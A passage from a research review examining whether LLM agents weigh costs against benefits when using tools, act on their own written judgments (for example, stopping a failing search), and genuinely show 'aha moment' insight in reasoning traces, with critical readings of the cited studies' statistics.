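So these models made searches whose average benefit was close to zero. But the researchers set fixed costs based on typical commercial prices, so their results show waste but not whether the models would have searched less at a higher price. Stating the price can help. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 earned a higher payoff when the prompt included the price of a call.

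### Giving the agent the missing probabilities

An agent may use tools poorly because it can't compare costs with benefits, or because it doesn't know what the benefits are. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, tried to separate these explanations with a small game. One of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can guess right away or check boxes first, but each check multiplies the final prize by a discount factor $\gamma$.

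Suppose the most likely box has a probability of 0.6 and $\gamma$ is 0.5. Guessing is worth 0.6, and checking can't be worth more than 0.5, so the agent should guess. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, it should check. The researchers' rule is to guess when the most likely box has a probability above $\gamma$ and otherwise to check that box.

This threshold is not exactly optimal. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a $\gamma$ of 0.65, an agent that follows it checks, which is worth 0.585, even though guessing is worth 0.6. Such cases arise only when the highest probability is a little below $\gamma$, and the loss is small.

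Qwen3-8B, a small open model, played 100 of these games in each of four conditions:

| Condition | Games that matched the researchers' policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities given, with written reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |
| Probabilities given, no written reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
| No probabilities, with written reasoning | 23% | 0.476 |
| No probabilities, no written reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |

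The best policy depends on the probabilities, so a model without them can match it only by luck. This makes the rise from 23% to 94% when the model was given them less impressive than it looks. The difference between 20% and 94% is more informative, because the model had the same information in both conditions. It used the probabilities almost perfectly when it reasoned in writing, but they hardly helped when it didn't. In this game, unlike in many of the cases described earlier, the model very probably reached its decisions through the reasoning in the trace.

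In more realistic tasks, someone has to estimate the probabilities first. Ding and colleagues gave the same model 1,000 factual questions and let it look up information once, at a discount that varied between questions. The agent should look something up when

$$\gamma \cdot p_{\text{lookup}} \ge p_{\text{direct}}$$

where the two probabilities are its chances of being right with and without the lookup. The model was right 57.8% of the time when it always looked things up. With a $\gamma$ of 0.5, it should therefore do so only when its chance of answering correctly unaided is below about 29%.

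The model's stated confidence was almost useless as a guide to its accuracy, differing from it by 0.618 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. A correction fitted on other questions reduced this error to 0.029. With the corrected probabilities in the prompt, the model looked things up less often when the price of doing so was higher. Its average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293, but both were well above the 0.226 it would have earned by never looking anything up.

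In a third task, the model had to read a data file in an unknown format, and could either test its assumptions about the format or run its code straight away. After reinforcement learning without estimates of how likely each format was, it always tested first, whatever the relative cost of the two actions. When the prompt also included these probabilities, estimated from the file's name, the trained model sometimes ran its code first, and did so less often when failed attempts cost more. Its average reward was 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the model that always tested. Always testing therefore earned almost as much as responding to costs, as was also true of the agent that always searches twice.

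### Showing the agent its remaining budget

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a "Budget Tracker" that adds the number of tool calls used and remaining to the agent's input after each tool result.

Without the tracker, extra budget had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web research questions, raising the limit from 30 searches to 100 increased the average number of searches only from 13.8 to 14.2. This is unsurprising, since the agent couldn't see its budget and had reached the lower limit on only 9% of questions. With the tracker and a budget of 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 12.6% to 14.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 improved by one to two percentage points. With the tracker and a budget of only 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 12.8% right, about the same as with a budget of 100 and no tracker,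 and cost 31% less.

The largest gain came in software repair. With a limit of 50 tool calls, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 36.8% of 500 problems without the tracker and 55.4% with it, although it made about 46 calls on average in both cases. The agent without the tracker was probably often cut off before it finished, while the agent that could see the limit finished in time. This ability is useful, but it is more like pacing oneself in an exam than marginal analysis.

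The tracker also does more than display numbers. The prompt for web research includes a schedule:

- With at least 70% of the budget left, send three to five queries at once.
- With 30% to 70% left, send two or three.
- With 10% to 30% left, send one.

An agent that obeys this schedule will search less as its budget runs down, without weighing the benefit of each search. The schedule's advice is the same with 8 of 10 searches left as with 80 of 100, and it doesn't depend on how promising the next search is. The gains in accuracy are real, but they can't show that the model worked out for itself how to use the budget.

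### A capacity to optimise, or instruction following

These explanations overlap, because a model told to maximise its payoff must work out which action has the highest payoff. The box game is evidence that even a small model can do this when the numbers are in the prompt and it can reason in writing. A model can follow a schedule of how many queries to send without doing this calculation.

To separate instruction-following from cost-benefit reasoning, a researcher could show the remaining budget without recommendations, or recommend numbers that are clearly wrong for the task. An agent that only follows instructions would use the wrong numbers, while one that compares costs with benefits should depart from them, at least if the prompt also tells it to maximise a stated payoff.

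If models have a general capacity and lack only the right inputs, they should also show that capacity in a different setting. Wang and Xu (2026) tested this in *AllocBench* with Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6 Sol. Sixty items of eight types arrive one at a time, and the model can buy three of the types. Each purchase earns a point for the current item and for every later item of that type, so it makes sense to wait and see which types are common. In one version the items are coloured balls. In another they are numerical problems, and the model buys a type by writing a program, but the payoff is the same whether or not the program works. In the full version, the program has to solve the problems.

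| Model | Bought at first sight: balls | Bought at first sight: code required | Bought at first sight: working code required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 39% | 100% |

The percentages are shares of purchases. Buying at first sight was more reasonable than these results suggest. Wang and Xu calculate that, for an agent with no idea how common each type is, waiting for a second appearance earns 37.0 points on average and buying at once earns 36.7. The gap in the actual test was much wider (43.0 against 34.6) because the researchers ensured that a rare type appeared among the first three items, which the models could not have known. But every version used the same sequences, and the first two also had the same payoffs, so a model weighing gains and losses should have behaved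 in much the same way in those two. Only GPT-5.6 Sol came close. Both GPT models ran with reasoning turned off, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

Wang and Xu also varied the price, for Haiku 4.5 only. At the highest price, 24 points per purchase, a type had to appear more than 24 times in 60 draws for Haiku to gain points by buying it. With three purchases allowed, Haiku bought 22.7% of the types it was seeing for the first time when purchases were free, and 5.7% at the highest price. When it had to write code, the rate stayed near 100% at every price. Wang and Xu conclude that Haiku's choices in the ball version broadly follow the optimum. Haiku did wait longer before buying when the price was higher, which is the right direction. But at the highest price it still bought something in every run, even though those purchases could hardly ever gain points, and it lost 33.4 points on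 average. It would have lost none by not buying.

Training can improve such behaviour on one task without improving it on another. After Wang and Xu trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the ball version, its rate of buying at first sight fell from 74% to 6%. But on the numerical problems, it bought at first sight about as often as the untrained model, even when it didn't have to write code.

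*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) gives a more encouraging example, in which an agent pays to inspect candidates before choosing one. The untrained model inspected all 14, at a cost of 134, and lost 40.71. After reinforcement learning, the model inspected only eight, at a cost of 27, chose the same candidate and gained 66.29. In its trace, it reasoned that more scouting "would only reduce my net value" unless it found something dramatically better, which it thought unlikely.

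This is almost exactly what a marginal analysis should contain, and stopping was the right decision. But the evidence is one pair of runs, picked as an illustration, at one set of prices. A model that had learned to stop after about eight inspections could have made the same choice and written the same sentence.

The newest models in these studies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, date from before September 2026, and their successors may do better.

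## Testing whether agents act on the judgments they write down

An agent that makes one search too many may have overrated the search, or it may have written that the search was pointless and then run it anyway. The number of searches is the same in both cases, which is why GPT-5.4's failure to use a larger budget in EcoAgent-Bench was hard to interpret. To distinguish these cases, researchers record the judgment the agent wrote at each decision, the action it took, and the best action given what it could have known.

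In the experiments below, the evidence for a knowing-doing gap comes from what the model writes, rather than from a probe as it did for tool use. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes a correct algorithm for a problem but fails to follow it when asked to solve the problem itself.

### A correct calculation and a different choice

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had the open model Gemma 2 27B play a game with coloured buttons. Each button paid random rewards around its own average, and the model had 50 presses to earn as much as it could. The prompt told it to use a standard method, the upper confidence bound (UCB), which gives button $a$ the value

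$$\text{UCB}_a = \bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the button's average reward so far, $n_a$ is how often the model has pressed it and $t$ is the total number of presses. The player presses the button with the highest value. The second term favours buttons the player knows little about, and an untried button has an infinite value.

The researchers counted a written calculation as correct if it ranked the right button highest, even if the numbers were slightly off. They called an action optimal if it was the button with the highest true value, and greedy if it was only the best of the buttons already tried. The 2026 conference version of *LLMs are Greedy Agents* gives this breakdown of all decisions in 64 games:

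| Written calculation | Optimal action | Greedy action | Other action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 21.6% | 58.1% | 10.6% | 90.3% |
| Wrong | 0.6% | 7.2% | 2.0% | 9.8% |

The published accounts are inconsistent about these percentages. The text usually reports that 87% of calculations were correct, and an appendix reports 89%, but the cells add up to 90%. Both versions also describe 58% as the share of correct calculations that led to a greedy action, but it is a share of all decisions. Of the correct calculations, 64% (58.1/90.3) led to a greedy action, which is the figure in both introductions, and only 24% led to the optimal action.

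The gap is also narrower than it sounds, because every greedy error happened while at least one button was still untried. Once the model has tried every button, the researchers count choosing the best one as optimal. Before that, the model only had to recognize that an untried button has an infinite value. The model mainly failed to try new buttons. When the researchers had it try each button once at the start, it played almost as well as the UCB method.

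In the example Schmied and colleagues print, the model has pressed only blue and green. It gives blue a value of 1.17, green 1.47 and the other buttons infinity, with the note "We'll explore these later". It then writes that green has the highest value, and presses green. The action matches the written conclusion, but the conclusion contradicts the values a few lines above it. A researcher who compared only the conclusion with the action would have missed this contradiction.

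*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared agents' stated conclusions with their moves in a betting game. Software that searched the free text for a conclusion found mismatches in 26.4% of decisions for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite, both small commercial models. When the prompt asked for an explicit decision tag, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. In the free text, the software had often picked out a move that the agent mentioned and then rejected. But a decision tag names the action itself, so a match between tag and move is little evidence that an agent acts on a judgment such as "this source is useless", which only implies an action.

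### Searching a source that has stopped working

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* tests that kind of judgment. Agents answered questions that required two facts, using a set of ten encyclopedia paragraphs for each question. They had eight actions, each of which could be a search, a keyword lookup or a final answer. In some runs the source failed, returning paragraphs that belonged to other questions. It either failed throughout, recovered after one, two or three results, or worked at first and failed from the third result on. Neither giving up at once nor always persisting was therefore a good policy.

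After each result, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the copy whether the last result was useful or useless, and discarded the copy, so the agent in the real run never saw the question. Every model with recorded judgments called a failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time. But when a search first returned a paragraph with one of the needed facts, most models called it useful 77–98% of the time, although Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time.

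These judgments rarely led an agent to stop searching. After judging five results in a row useless, from a source that always failed, Qwen3-8B stopped and answered on 1 of 292 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1 of 284, and the larger Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284. On the remaining questions, the agents generally searched until they ran out of actions and gave no answer. When software made Haiku answer after the fifth judgment, it got 114 of the 284 questions right from memory. Three smaller models were right 15–17% of the time if they answered at that point, and at most 7% of the time if they kept searching.

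In these runs, the researchers did not tell the agent in its prompt that its actions were limited, that an unanswered question counted as wrong, or that it could answer from memory. Without this information, an agent that avoids guessing might reasonably have kept looking, so they later tested prompts that included it.

### Stopping on the evidence or by the clock

The researchers had planned to compare how often agents answered after long and short runs of failed results. But if a source fails from the start, the length of the run equals the number of steps the agent has taken. An agent that always answers after five results, whatever they contain, would then seem to respond to evidence. In a simulation, an agent that always answered at its sixth action scored +0.50 on this measure.

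They therefore compared decisions at the same step. Suppose an agent has seen five results, and consider two possible histories:

- A: useless, useless, useless, useless, useless
- B: useless, useful, useless, useless, useless

An agent that stops after five useless results in a row answers in A and continues in B. An agent that stops after any five results answers in both, and an agent that waits for the deadline answers in neither. If $A_t$ and $B_t$ are the two kinds of history after $t$ results, the time-matched contrast is

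$$\Delta = \sum_{t=3}^{6} w_t\left[P(\text{answer} \mid A_t) - P(\text{answer} \mid B_t)\right]$$

where the weights $w_t$ add up to 1 and depend on how many decisions of each kind there are at each step. The contrast is zero for an agent that stops by the clock or at the deadline, and positive for one that stops because useless results have accumulated.

All four open models scored slightly below zero, from −0.02 to −0.11. In history B the agent already has a useful result and may know enough to answer, which lowers the contrast, so the negative scores don't show that useless results made the models persist. In a regression that separated this influence from that of useless results, each further useless result changed the smaller models' probability of answering by no more than two percentage points.

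A very patient agent, such as one that would stop after seven useless results, also scores zero on this contrast because the run ends first. But the researchers also allowed some agents sixteen actions. With a permanently failing source, Qwen3-8B answered only 13 of 300 questions and Llama-3.1-8B answered 16. Both made more than 15 tool calls per question on average, so patience doesn't explain their behaviour.

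### What more information changed

The researchers then gave agents different combinations of the missing information. For two of the models, the table shows the contrast and the share of questions answered correctly, averaged over six patterns of failure and recovery.

| What the researchers added | Qwen3-8B: contrast | Qwen3-8B: correct | Qwen3-32B: contrast | Qwen3-32B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
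| Nothing | −0.06 | 44.8% | −0.07 | 50.9% |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.32 | 42.3% | +0.01 | 51.7% |
| Permission and a stated budget | −0.20 | 46.4% | 0.00 | 58.1% |
| Permission, budget and a price per call | −0.19 | 45.8% | +0.09 | 57.5% |
| Permission and a stopping rule in words | −0.18 | 43.9% | +0.08 | 52.6% |
| Running count of useless results | −0.15 | 42.6% | – | – |
| Stopping rule enforced by software | +0.33 | 47.4% | +0.33 | 57.2% |

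Giving Qwen3-8B permission to stop made it stop too readily. When the source would have recovered after three failures, the model answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result.

With a stated budget and a countdown, the three smaller models did answer, but mostly with their last action. Doubling the budget moved their typical answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth. Qwen3-8B's tool calls on a permanently failing source rose from 5.8 to 12.0 per question, but its success there did not improve. Waiting for a known deadline is harmless when calls carry no penalty, and for several models a stated budget worked as well as the enforced rule or better. When each call deducted 0.05 points and a correct answer earned 1, waiting wasted points, but the smaller models still mostly answered at the deadline.

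Claude Haiku 4.5 earned a higher payoff when the prompt stated the price. It answered nearly every question, and its success rate rose from 51.8% to 66.3%. But the gain doesn't show that Haiku weighed the price. Haiku was hardly more likely to answer after an unbroken run of failures than after a shorter one at the same step. The prompt with the price also included the budget and permission to answer from memory, which the researchers never gave Haiku without the price. They had also fixed some formatting problems that affected the earlier runs.

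Telling agents in the prompt to stop and answer from memory after five consecutive useless results helped a little. The contrast measures almost exactly this behavior. Llama-3.1-8B scored +0.09 and Qwen3-32B scored +0.08, compared with +0.37 and +0.33 when software enforced the same rule.

The agents might have judged each result correctly but lost count. To test this, the researchers wrote each judgment and the running count into the conversation and asked the agent to weigh continuing against answering. The three smaller models still scored between −0.14 and −0.24. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, answered many more questions correctly (36.0%, up from 19.2%), but it did so by stopping early regardless of the evidence.

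### Letting software make the decision

Under the enforced rule, the software running the agent removed the search tools after five consecutive judgments of "useless", so the agent could only answer. Because this guarantees a positive contrast, the change in success rate is more informative. Success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Haiku, and agents stopped at the same point when the budget doubled. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* similarly recommends that when models can't follow their own algorithms, an ordinary program should run the algorithms instead.

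A crude detector that called a result useless when it shared few words with the question produced about the same gain, so the agent's own judgment was not essential. The rule also cannot account for whether the source will recover. The researchers chose the threshold of five for sources that recovered after at most three failures. When sources recovered only after five failures, the rule made Qwen3-8B give up just too soon, and its success rate fell from 41.0% to 19.7%.

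In another version, software looked for the judgments in the agent's written thoughts instead of asking for them separately. For three of the four open models, the success rate stayed within one percentage point of the rate under the enforced rule. The fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, rarely wrote a judgment. So the traces contained information the agents could have used to decide when to stop, and a simple keyword search was enough to extract it.

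### Stronger models and reasoning modes

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that partly followed the evidence without help. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the source had failed from the start than if it had failed only from the third result. It answered on 69 of 100 questions with a permanently failing source. In a separate run with the rule enforced, the rule took effect on 65 of the 100 questions. Without enforcement, Sonnet had used up its budget on 29 of those 65. Enforcing the rule raised its success with permanently failing sources from 40% to 51%.

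Switching on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode had a much larger effect. The model answered 97% of questions whose source failed permanently, up from 11%. But it also answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions whose source would have recovered after two failures. The researchers conclude that a reasoning mode makes agents stop earlier regardless of the evidence.

That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The contrast was +0.01, but its 95% interval was wide (−0.18 to +0.17) because the model had usually answered by its third action, leaving few later decisions to compare. An agent that followed the evidence but gave up too soon, after two useless results, would produce much the same pattern. The reasoning mode also raised average success from 46.4% to 54.0% across the four failure patterns tested.

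*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of reasoning modes. It compares how often a model correctly judges that it needs a tool but acts wrongly with how often it misjudges the need but acts correctly. The difference was 42.58 percentage points for one version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for the version trained to reason. The paper infers that reasoning turns correct judgments into tool calls. But every task in this part of the benchmark required a tool, so a model that always called one would never act wrongly. A difference near zero can also mean that both kinds of mismatch are equally common.

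### Weekly orders with written reasons

Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, tested a longer task than stopping a search, which is a single decision with few options. An agent ordered stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Sea freight cost about $4 per unit and took at least three weeks, while air freight cost $15 and took one week. Each unit of unmet demand cost $20. Problems could arise with demand, the supplier, freight rates, the port, product quality or the canal route, but the agent saw only indirect signs of them, such as the number of days ships waited for a berth. Each order had to include a written rationale, so every run produced 26 statements of what the agent thought was happening.

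Deb and Krishnan compared each agent with two other policies that faced the same events. The simpler one ignored all warning signs and topped up stock to a fixed target every week. The better one used the same weekly readings as the agent to update the probability of each hidden problem, simulated about 200 possible futures, and chose the cheapest of a small set of actions. This makes it a fairer standard than a policy that can see the hidden problems directly. An agent's skill score is

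$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{simple}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{simple}} - C_{\text{reference}}}$$

where each $C$ is a total cost. In one run, labelled seed 1, the simple policy cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 on average and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Sonnet's skill was therefore $(9101 - 8539)/(9101 - 6932) = 0.26$, which means that it achieved about a quarter of the possible saving. An agent that costs more than the simple policy has a negative score.

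Each of four models played the same 50 sequences of events once:

| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill | Runs cheaper than the simple policy | Stock ran out, problem named | Stock ran out, problem not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 | 24% | 12% |
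| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 | 26% | 11% |

The last two columns cover weeks with a real hidden problem. The models named similar shares of these problems, usually in the week the problem began, but their costs differed greatly. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly at acting on their beliefs, not at forming them.

But an agent can identify a problem correctly and still misjudge how it will develop. The reference policy knew the true probabilities that each problem would start, continue or end, while the agents had only a description in words. An agent that correctly wrote "the port is congested" but expected the congestion to clear in a week would order the wrong amount. Deb and Krishnan's measure would count this as a failure to act on its judgment, although the agent had acted on a mistaken forecast.

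### Doing too little and paying too much

In the seed 1 run, Sonnet noted the port congestion in week 16 and immediately skipped a sea order. By week 22 it had no stock, but it ordered nothing because it had 104 units in transit and "ordering more now would only add to an already oversized pipeline". The congestion it had just described was holding up those units. Sonnet ended four consecutive weeks with no stock, which cost $660 to $823 a week. The reference policy kept placing modest orders, which arrived after the port had cleared.

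Sonnet's rationale in week 22 reads like marginal analysis, since it compares the cover another order would add with the extra holding costs. Its decision to order nothing follows from that reasoning. Its mistake, visible in the trace, was counting the trapped units as available. This is closer to the error in the button game than to the error of an agent that calls a source useless and then searches it again.

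DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the opposite in another run, in which the canal closed for two weeks. It identified the closure, then locked in freight rates for four weeks, flew in extra units and ordered 80 more by sea. It already had 117 units in transit, and demand was about 20 a week. After the canal reopened, the company still had to pay for the extra stock and freight. DeepSeek's skill score for the run was −1.45.

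The same model can show both failings. Sonnet froze on seed 1 but overspent in other runs. It cost more than the simple policy in ten runs. One of these has no skill score because the simple policy also cost less than the reference policy. In each of the other nine, Sonnet spent more on air freight alone than its extra cost over the simple policy.

Deb and Krishnan also fault GPT-5.4 for underusing its options. In 63% of the runs with serious quality problems, it never paid for an inspection, although it named the problems in its rationales. At the benchmark's prices, this was often the right choice, so an agent that names a problem and does nothing about it may have compared the cost with the benefit correctly. During serious quality problems, about 6% of units are defective, or 1.2 units in a batch of 20, and an inspection recovers about 70% of them, or 0.84 units. Each recovered unit saves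 $15 in rework and at most another $20 in lost sales, so an inspection costs $40 and saves at most about $29.

### Why harder weeks distort the rate

Deb and Krishnan define the knowing-doing rate as the share of correctly diagnosed problem weeks in which stock still ran out. It ranged from 24% to 34%, and from 34% to 43% in runs where port congestion lasted for weeks while demand rose. These figures are weak evidence that agents recognise problems and fail to respond, because stock ran out less often in weeks when the agents missed the problem (see table). Presumably, severe problems are both easier to notice and more likely to empty the shelves.

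An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an agent faces 50 severe weeks and 50 mild ones. Stock runs out in 50% of the severe weeks and 10% of the mild ones, whatever the agent writes. The agent names the problem in 90% of the severe weeks and 50% of the mild ones.

| | Severe weeks | Mild weeks | Expected stockouts | Stockout rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem named | 45 | 25 | 22.5 + 2.5 = 25 | 36% |
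| Problem not named | 5 | 25 | 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 | 17% |

These rates are close to Sonnet's 34% and 19%, even though the agent's diagnosis in the example has no effect on its stock. Timing adds to the distortion because sea freight takes at least three weeks, so a shortage in the week of a correct diagnosis may result from an order placed weeks earlier. A better baseline would be how often the reference policy runs out of stock in the same weeks.

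A low rate isn't necessarily good either, because an agent can avoid shortages by overspending. Grok had the lowest rate of the four, but it cost more than the simple policy in most runs. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found something similar in cancer treatment decisions. In 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, models listed the right option but didn't commit to it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, but only because it committed more readily, often to a wrong treatment. In medicine, asking for more information can also be a better decision than committing to a treatment.

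### Why judgments and actions come apart

An agent might keep searching a useless source because it expects the source to recover. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* asked copies of the agents to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing, so a mistaken belief may explain part of its behaviour. It doesn't explain the behaviour of the other two models. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering, and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443.

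Missing instructions explain more, since most agents answered once they knew about the deadline and the penalty for not answering. But the smaller models then followed the deadline rather than the evidence. They did so even when the prompt included a price, and Llama still did so in part when the prompt included the rule.

Agents' actions also depend on the alternatives available. In one variant, the agents could use a slower, more expensive backup search, which the prompt suggested for when the main search was not useful. By the fourth action on a failing source, Qwen3-8B had switched to the backup on 73% of questions and Qwen3-32B on 95%, typically after the first useless result. The same two models almost never gave up searching to answer from memory, so their judgments may influence some actions, such as trying another source, more than others. Llama switched on only 17% of questions,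 so this pattern doesn't hold for every model.

A judgment can also fail to influence an action even when the model writes it down, as the experiment with the running count suggests. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) found a similar separation inside models. Interventions that strongly changed a model's judgment that an action should be blocked had much less effect on whether it preferred that action. But written reasoning can still affect actions. When Okcu and colleagues transplanted the opening of a model's reasoning from one maze decision into another, the model's forced move followed the transplanted text. They caution that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure.

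Finally, the agent may write a judgment only because the format requires one. In STOCKTAKE, the simulation doesn't advance until the agent supplies a rationale, and the grader counts reporting a symptom as naming the problem. A rationale that repeats the 16-day berth wait from the week's data can therefore score as a diagnosis of port congestion, even if the agent didn't use that figure to choose its order. The search agents also had to write a thought before every action. Their written judgments agreed with the separately collected ones 87–96% of the time, but the judgments could be this consistent without the agents using them. To test whether agents use their judgments in STOCKTAKE, a researcher could keep the week's data fixed, resample the rationale until it describes the congestion differently, and check whether the order size changes.

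## Testing claims that a model had an insight or passed through stages

An agent that mentions the cost of searching in its sixth task but not in its first seems to have learned something along the way. Stories like this are easy to read into traces. They make three different claims, which need different evidence:

- **Insight within a trace.** While working on one problem, the model drops a failing approach and finds a better one.
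- **Stages across training.** Training changes the model's weights, and checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training) behave differently.
- **Growth over a long run.** An agent handles many tasks in a row, or keeps a diary, and its later text seems wiser than its earlier text.

During a long run, the model's weights normally stay fixed, and only the text in its input changes, such as earlier results and the agent's own notes. The agent may use that text well, but if someone deletes it, the agent returns to its starting state.

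### The "aha moment"

The best-known claim that a model had an insight comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. While working on an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and then started again step by step. DeepSeek presented this as a sign that the model had learned to rethink.

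The printed excerpt is weak evidence of insight. After the announcement, the model squares both sides of the equation, as it did the first time, and the excerpt ends before any new idea or answer appears. DeepSeek also uses "aha moment" for a sudden rise, during training, in how often the model wrote "wait" while reflecting. A single trace can't support a claim about how the model changed during training.

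In a 2025 blog post, Liu, Chen and colleagues tested several families of base models, which have not yet had any reinforcement learning, on 500 mathematics questions, sampling eight responses to each. All except the Llama 3 models already wrote phrases of self-reflection, often without reaching the right answer. The post did not test DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) did, and found "Aha" and "wait" in its responses too. Reinforcement learning made reflection more frequent in R1-Zero than in its base model, but reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

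### Where "wait" comes from

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. They examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from base models that almost never used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. One model wrote it four times in about 2.4 million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, though its starting score was low partly because of the prompt format. Other openers, such as "hmm" and "hold on", did not take the word's place.

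By contrast, 13 of 14 models began using the word "wait" when developers trained them to imitate reasoning traces. In OLMo-3, whose developers released checkpoints from every phase, the word's rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens during mid-training, when the data included such traces. Later reinforcement learning raised it from about 5 to a peak of 17.

Kou and colleagues also planted arithmetic errors in partly finished solutions. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3's use of words like "wait" better distinguished errors from correct steps, but the model also used these words more readily in general. So a surge in "wait" can accompany some improvement in noticing errors. But accuracy can also rise steeply without the word, so counting it is a poor way to tell when a model gained a new ability.

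### Looking for insight in a million traces

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, turned the aha moment into something they could measure. They trained three small open models by reinforcement learning and tested them every 50 training steps. The tasks were cryptic crosswords, MATH-500 and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a grid to free one of them. The models attempted each problem eight times at each checkpoint and temperature, which produced more than a million traces.

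A checkpoint $k$ counts as an aha moment for a problem if it meets three conditions:

1. **Earlier failure.** At every earlier checkpoint, the model's chance of solving the problem was below a threshold $\delta_1$.
2. **Earlier stability.** At every earlier checkpoint, the share of traces with a change of approach was below $\delta_2$.
3. **Gain.** At checkpoint $k$, traces with a change of approach are correct more often than traces in general, by more than $\delta_3$:

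$$P_k(\text{correct} \mid \text{shift}) - P_k(\text{correct}) > \delta_3$$

A trace contained a "shift" if it included a phrase such as "wait" or "hold on" and GPT-4o judged that the model had then changed its approach. GPT-4o's labels agreed well with the majority vote of human annotators (a kappa of 0.79), but the comparison covered only 20 traces. The annotators also agreed much less with one another (a kappa of 0.42).

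Shifts appeared in 6.3% of traces. Of those, 6.6% were correct, compared with 29.0% of traces without a shift. Only 1.79% of samples met all three conditions, and shifts did not become more helpful as training went on.

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Correct with a shift | Correct without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.7% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
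| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 28.2% | 45.7% |

The pooled figures exaggerate the gap, because about 70% of all shifts came from Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. The gap in mathematics is clearer, but it partly reflects the difficulty of the problems. When the researchers compared traces of the same problem, the smallest model's gap shrank from 18 points to about eight.

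Like the self-corrections that Nyandwi and colleagues counted, shifts may be more common in traces that are already going badly, so even an eight-point gap doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that shifts do harm. Resampling from the point just before a shift would be a better test of its effect.

Shifts may also have been rare because of the models and the method. Two of the three models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and Kou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone rarely leads such models to write "wait". Training also raised the smallest model's accuracy in mathematics only from 31% to 35%, so there may have been few insights to find. The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1 and found only three shifts in 500 traces at a temperature of zero. But they kept only the first 4,096 characters of each trace, and R1 often writes far more.

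The third condition can also be met by luck. In each of the five mathematical examples in the paper, only one of the eight traces was correct, and it was also the only one with a shift, which gives a gain of 87.5 points. If shifts and correctness were unrelated, the one shift would still fall on the one correct trace one time in eight. Two of the five traces scored as correct end in impossible answers, −1/27 for a sum of absolute values and −1/8 for a sum of two positive numbers. The scoring evidently contains errors, so even the few aha moments the study found are doubtful.

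### Triggering doubt

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro then tried to cause reconsideration deliberately. They ran each problem a second time with an added cue, such as "Wait, something is not right, we need to reconsider". On MATH-500, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, a gain of 8.41 points. That figure covers all traces. In a somewhat larger set, the gain was 15.4 points for the fifth of traces in which the model had been most uncertain about its next words, and 5.8 points for the rest.

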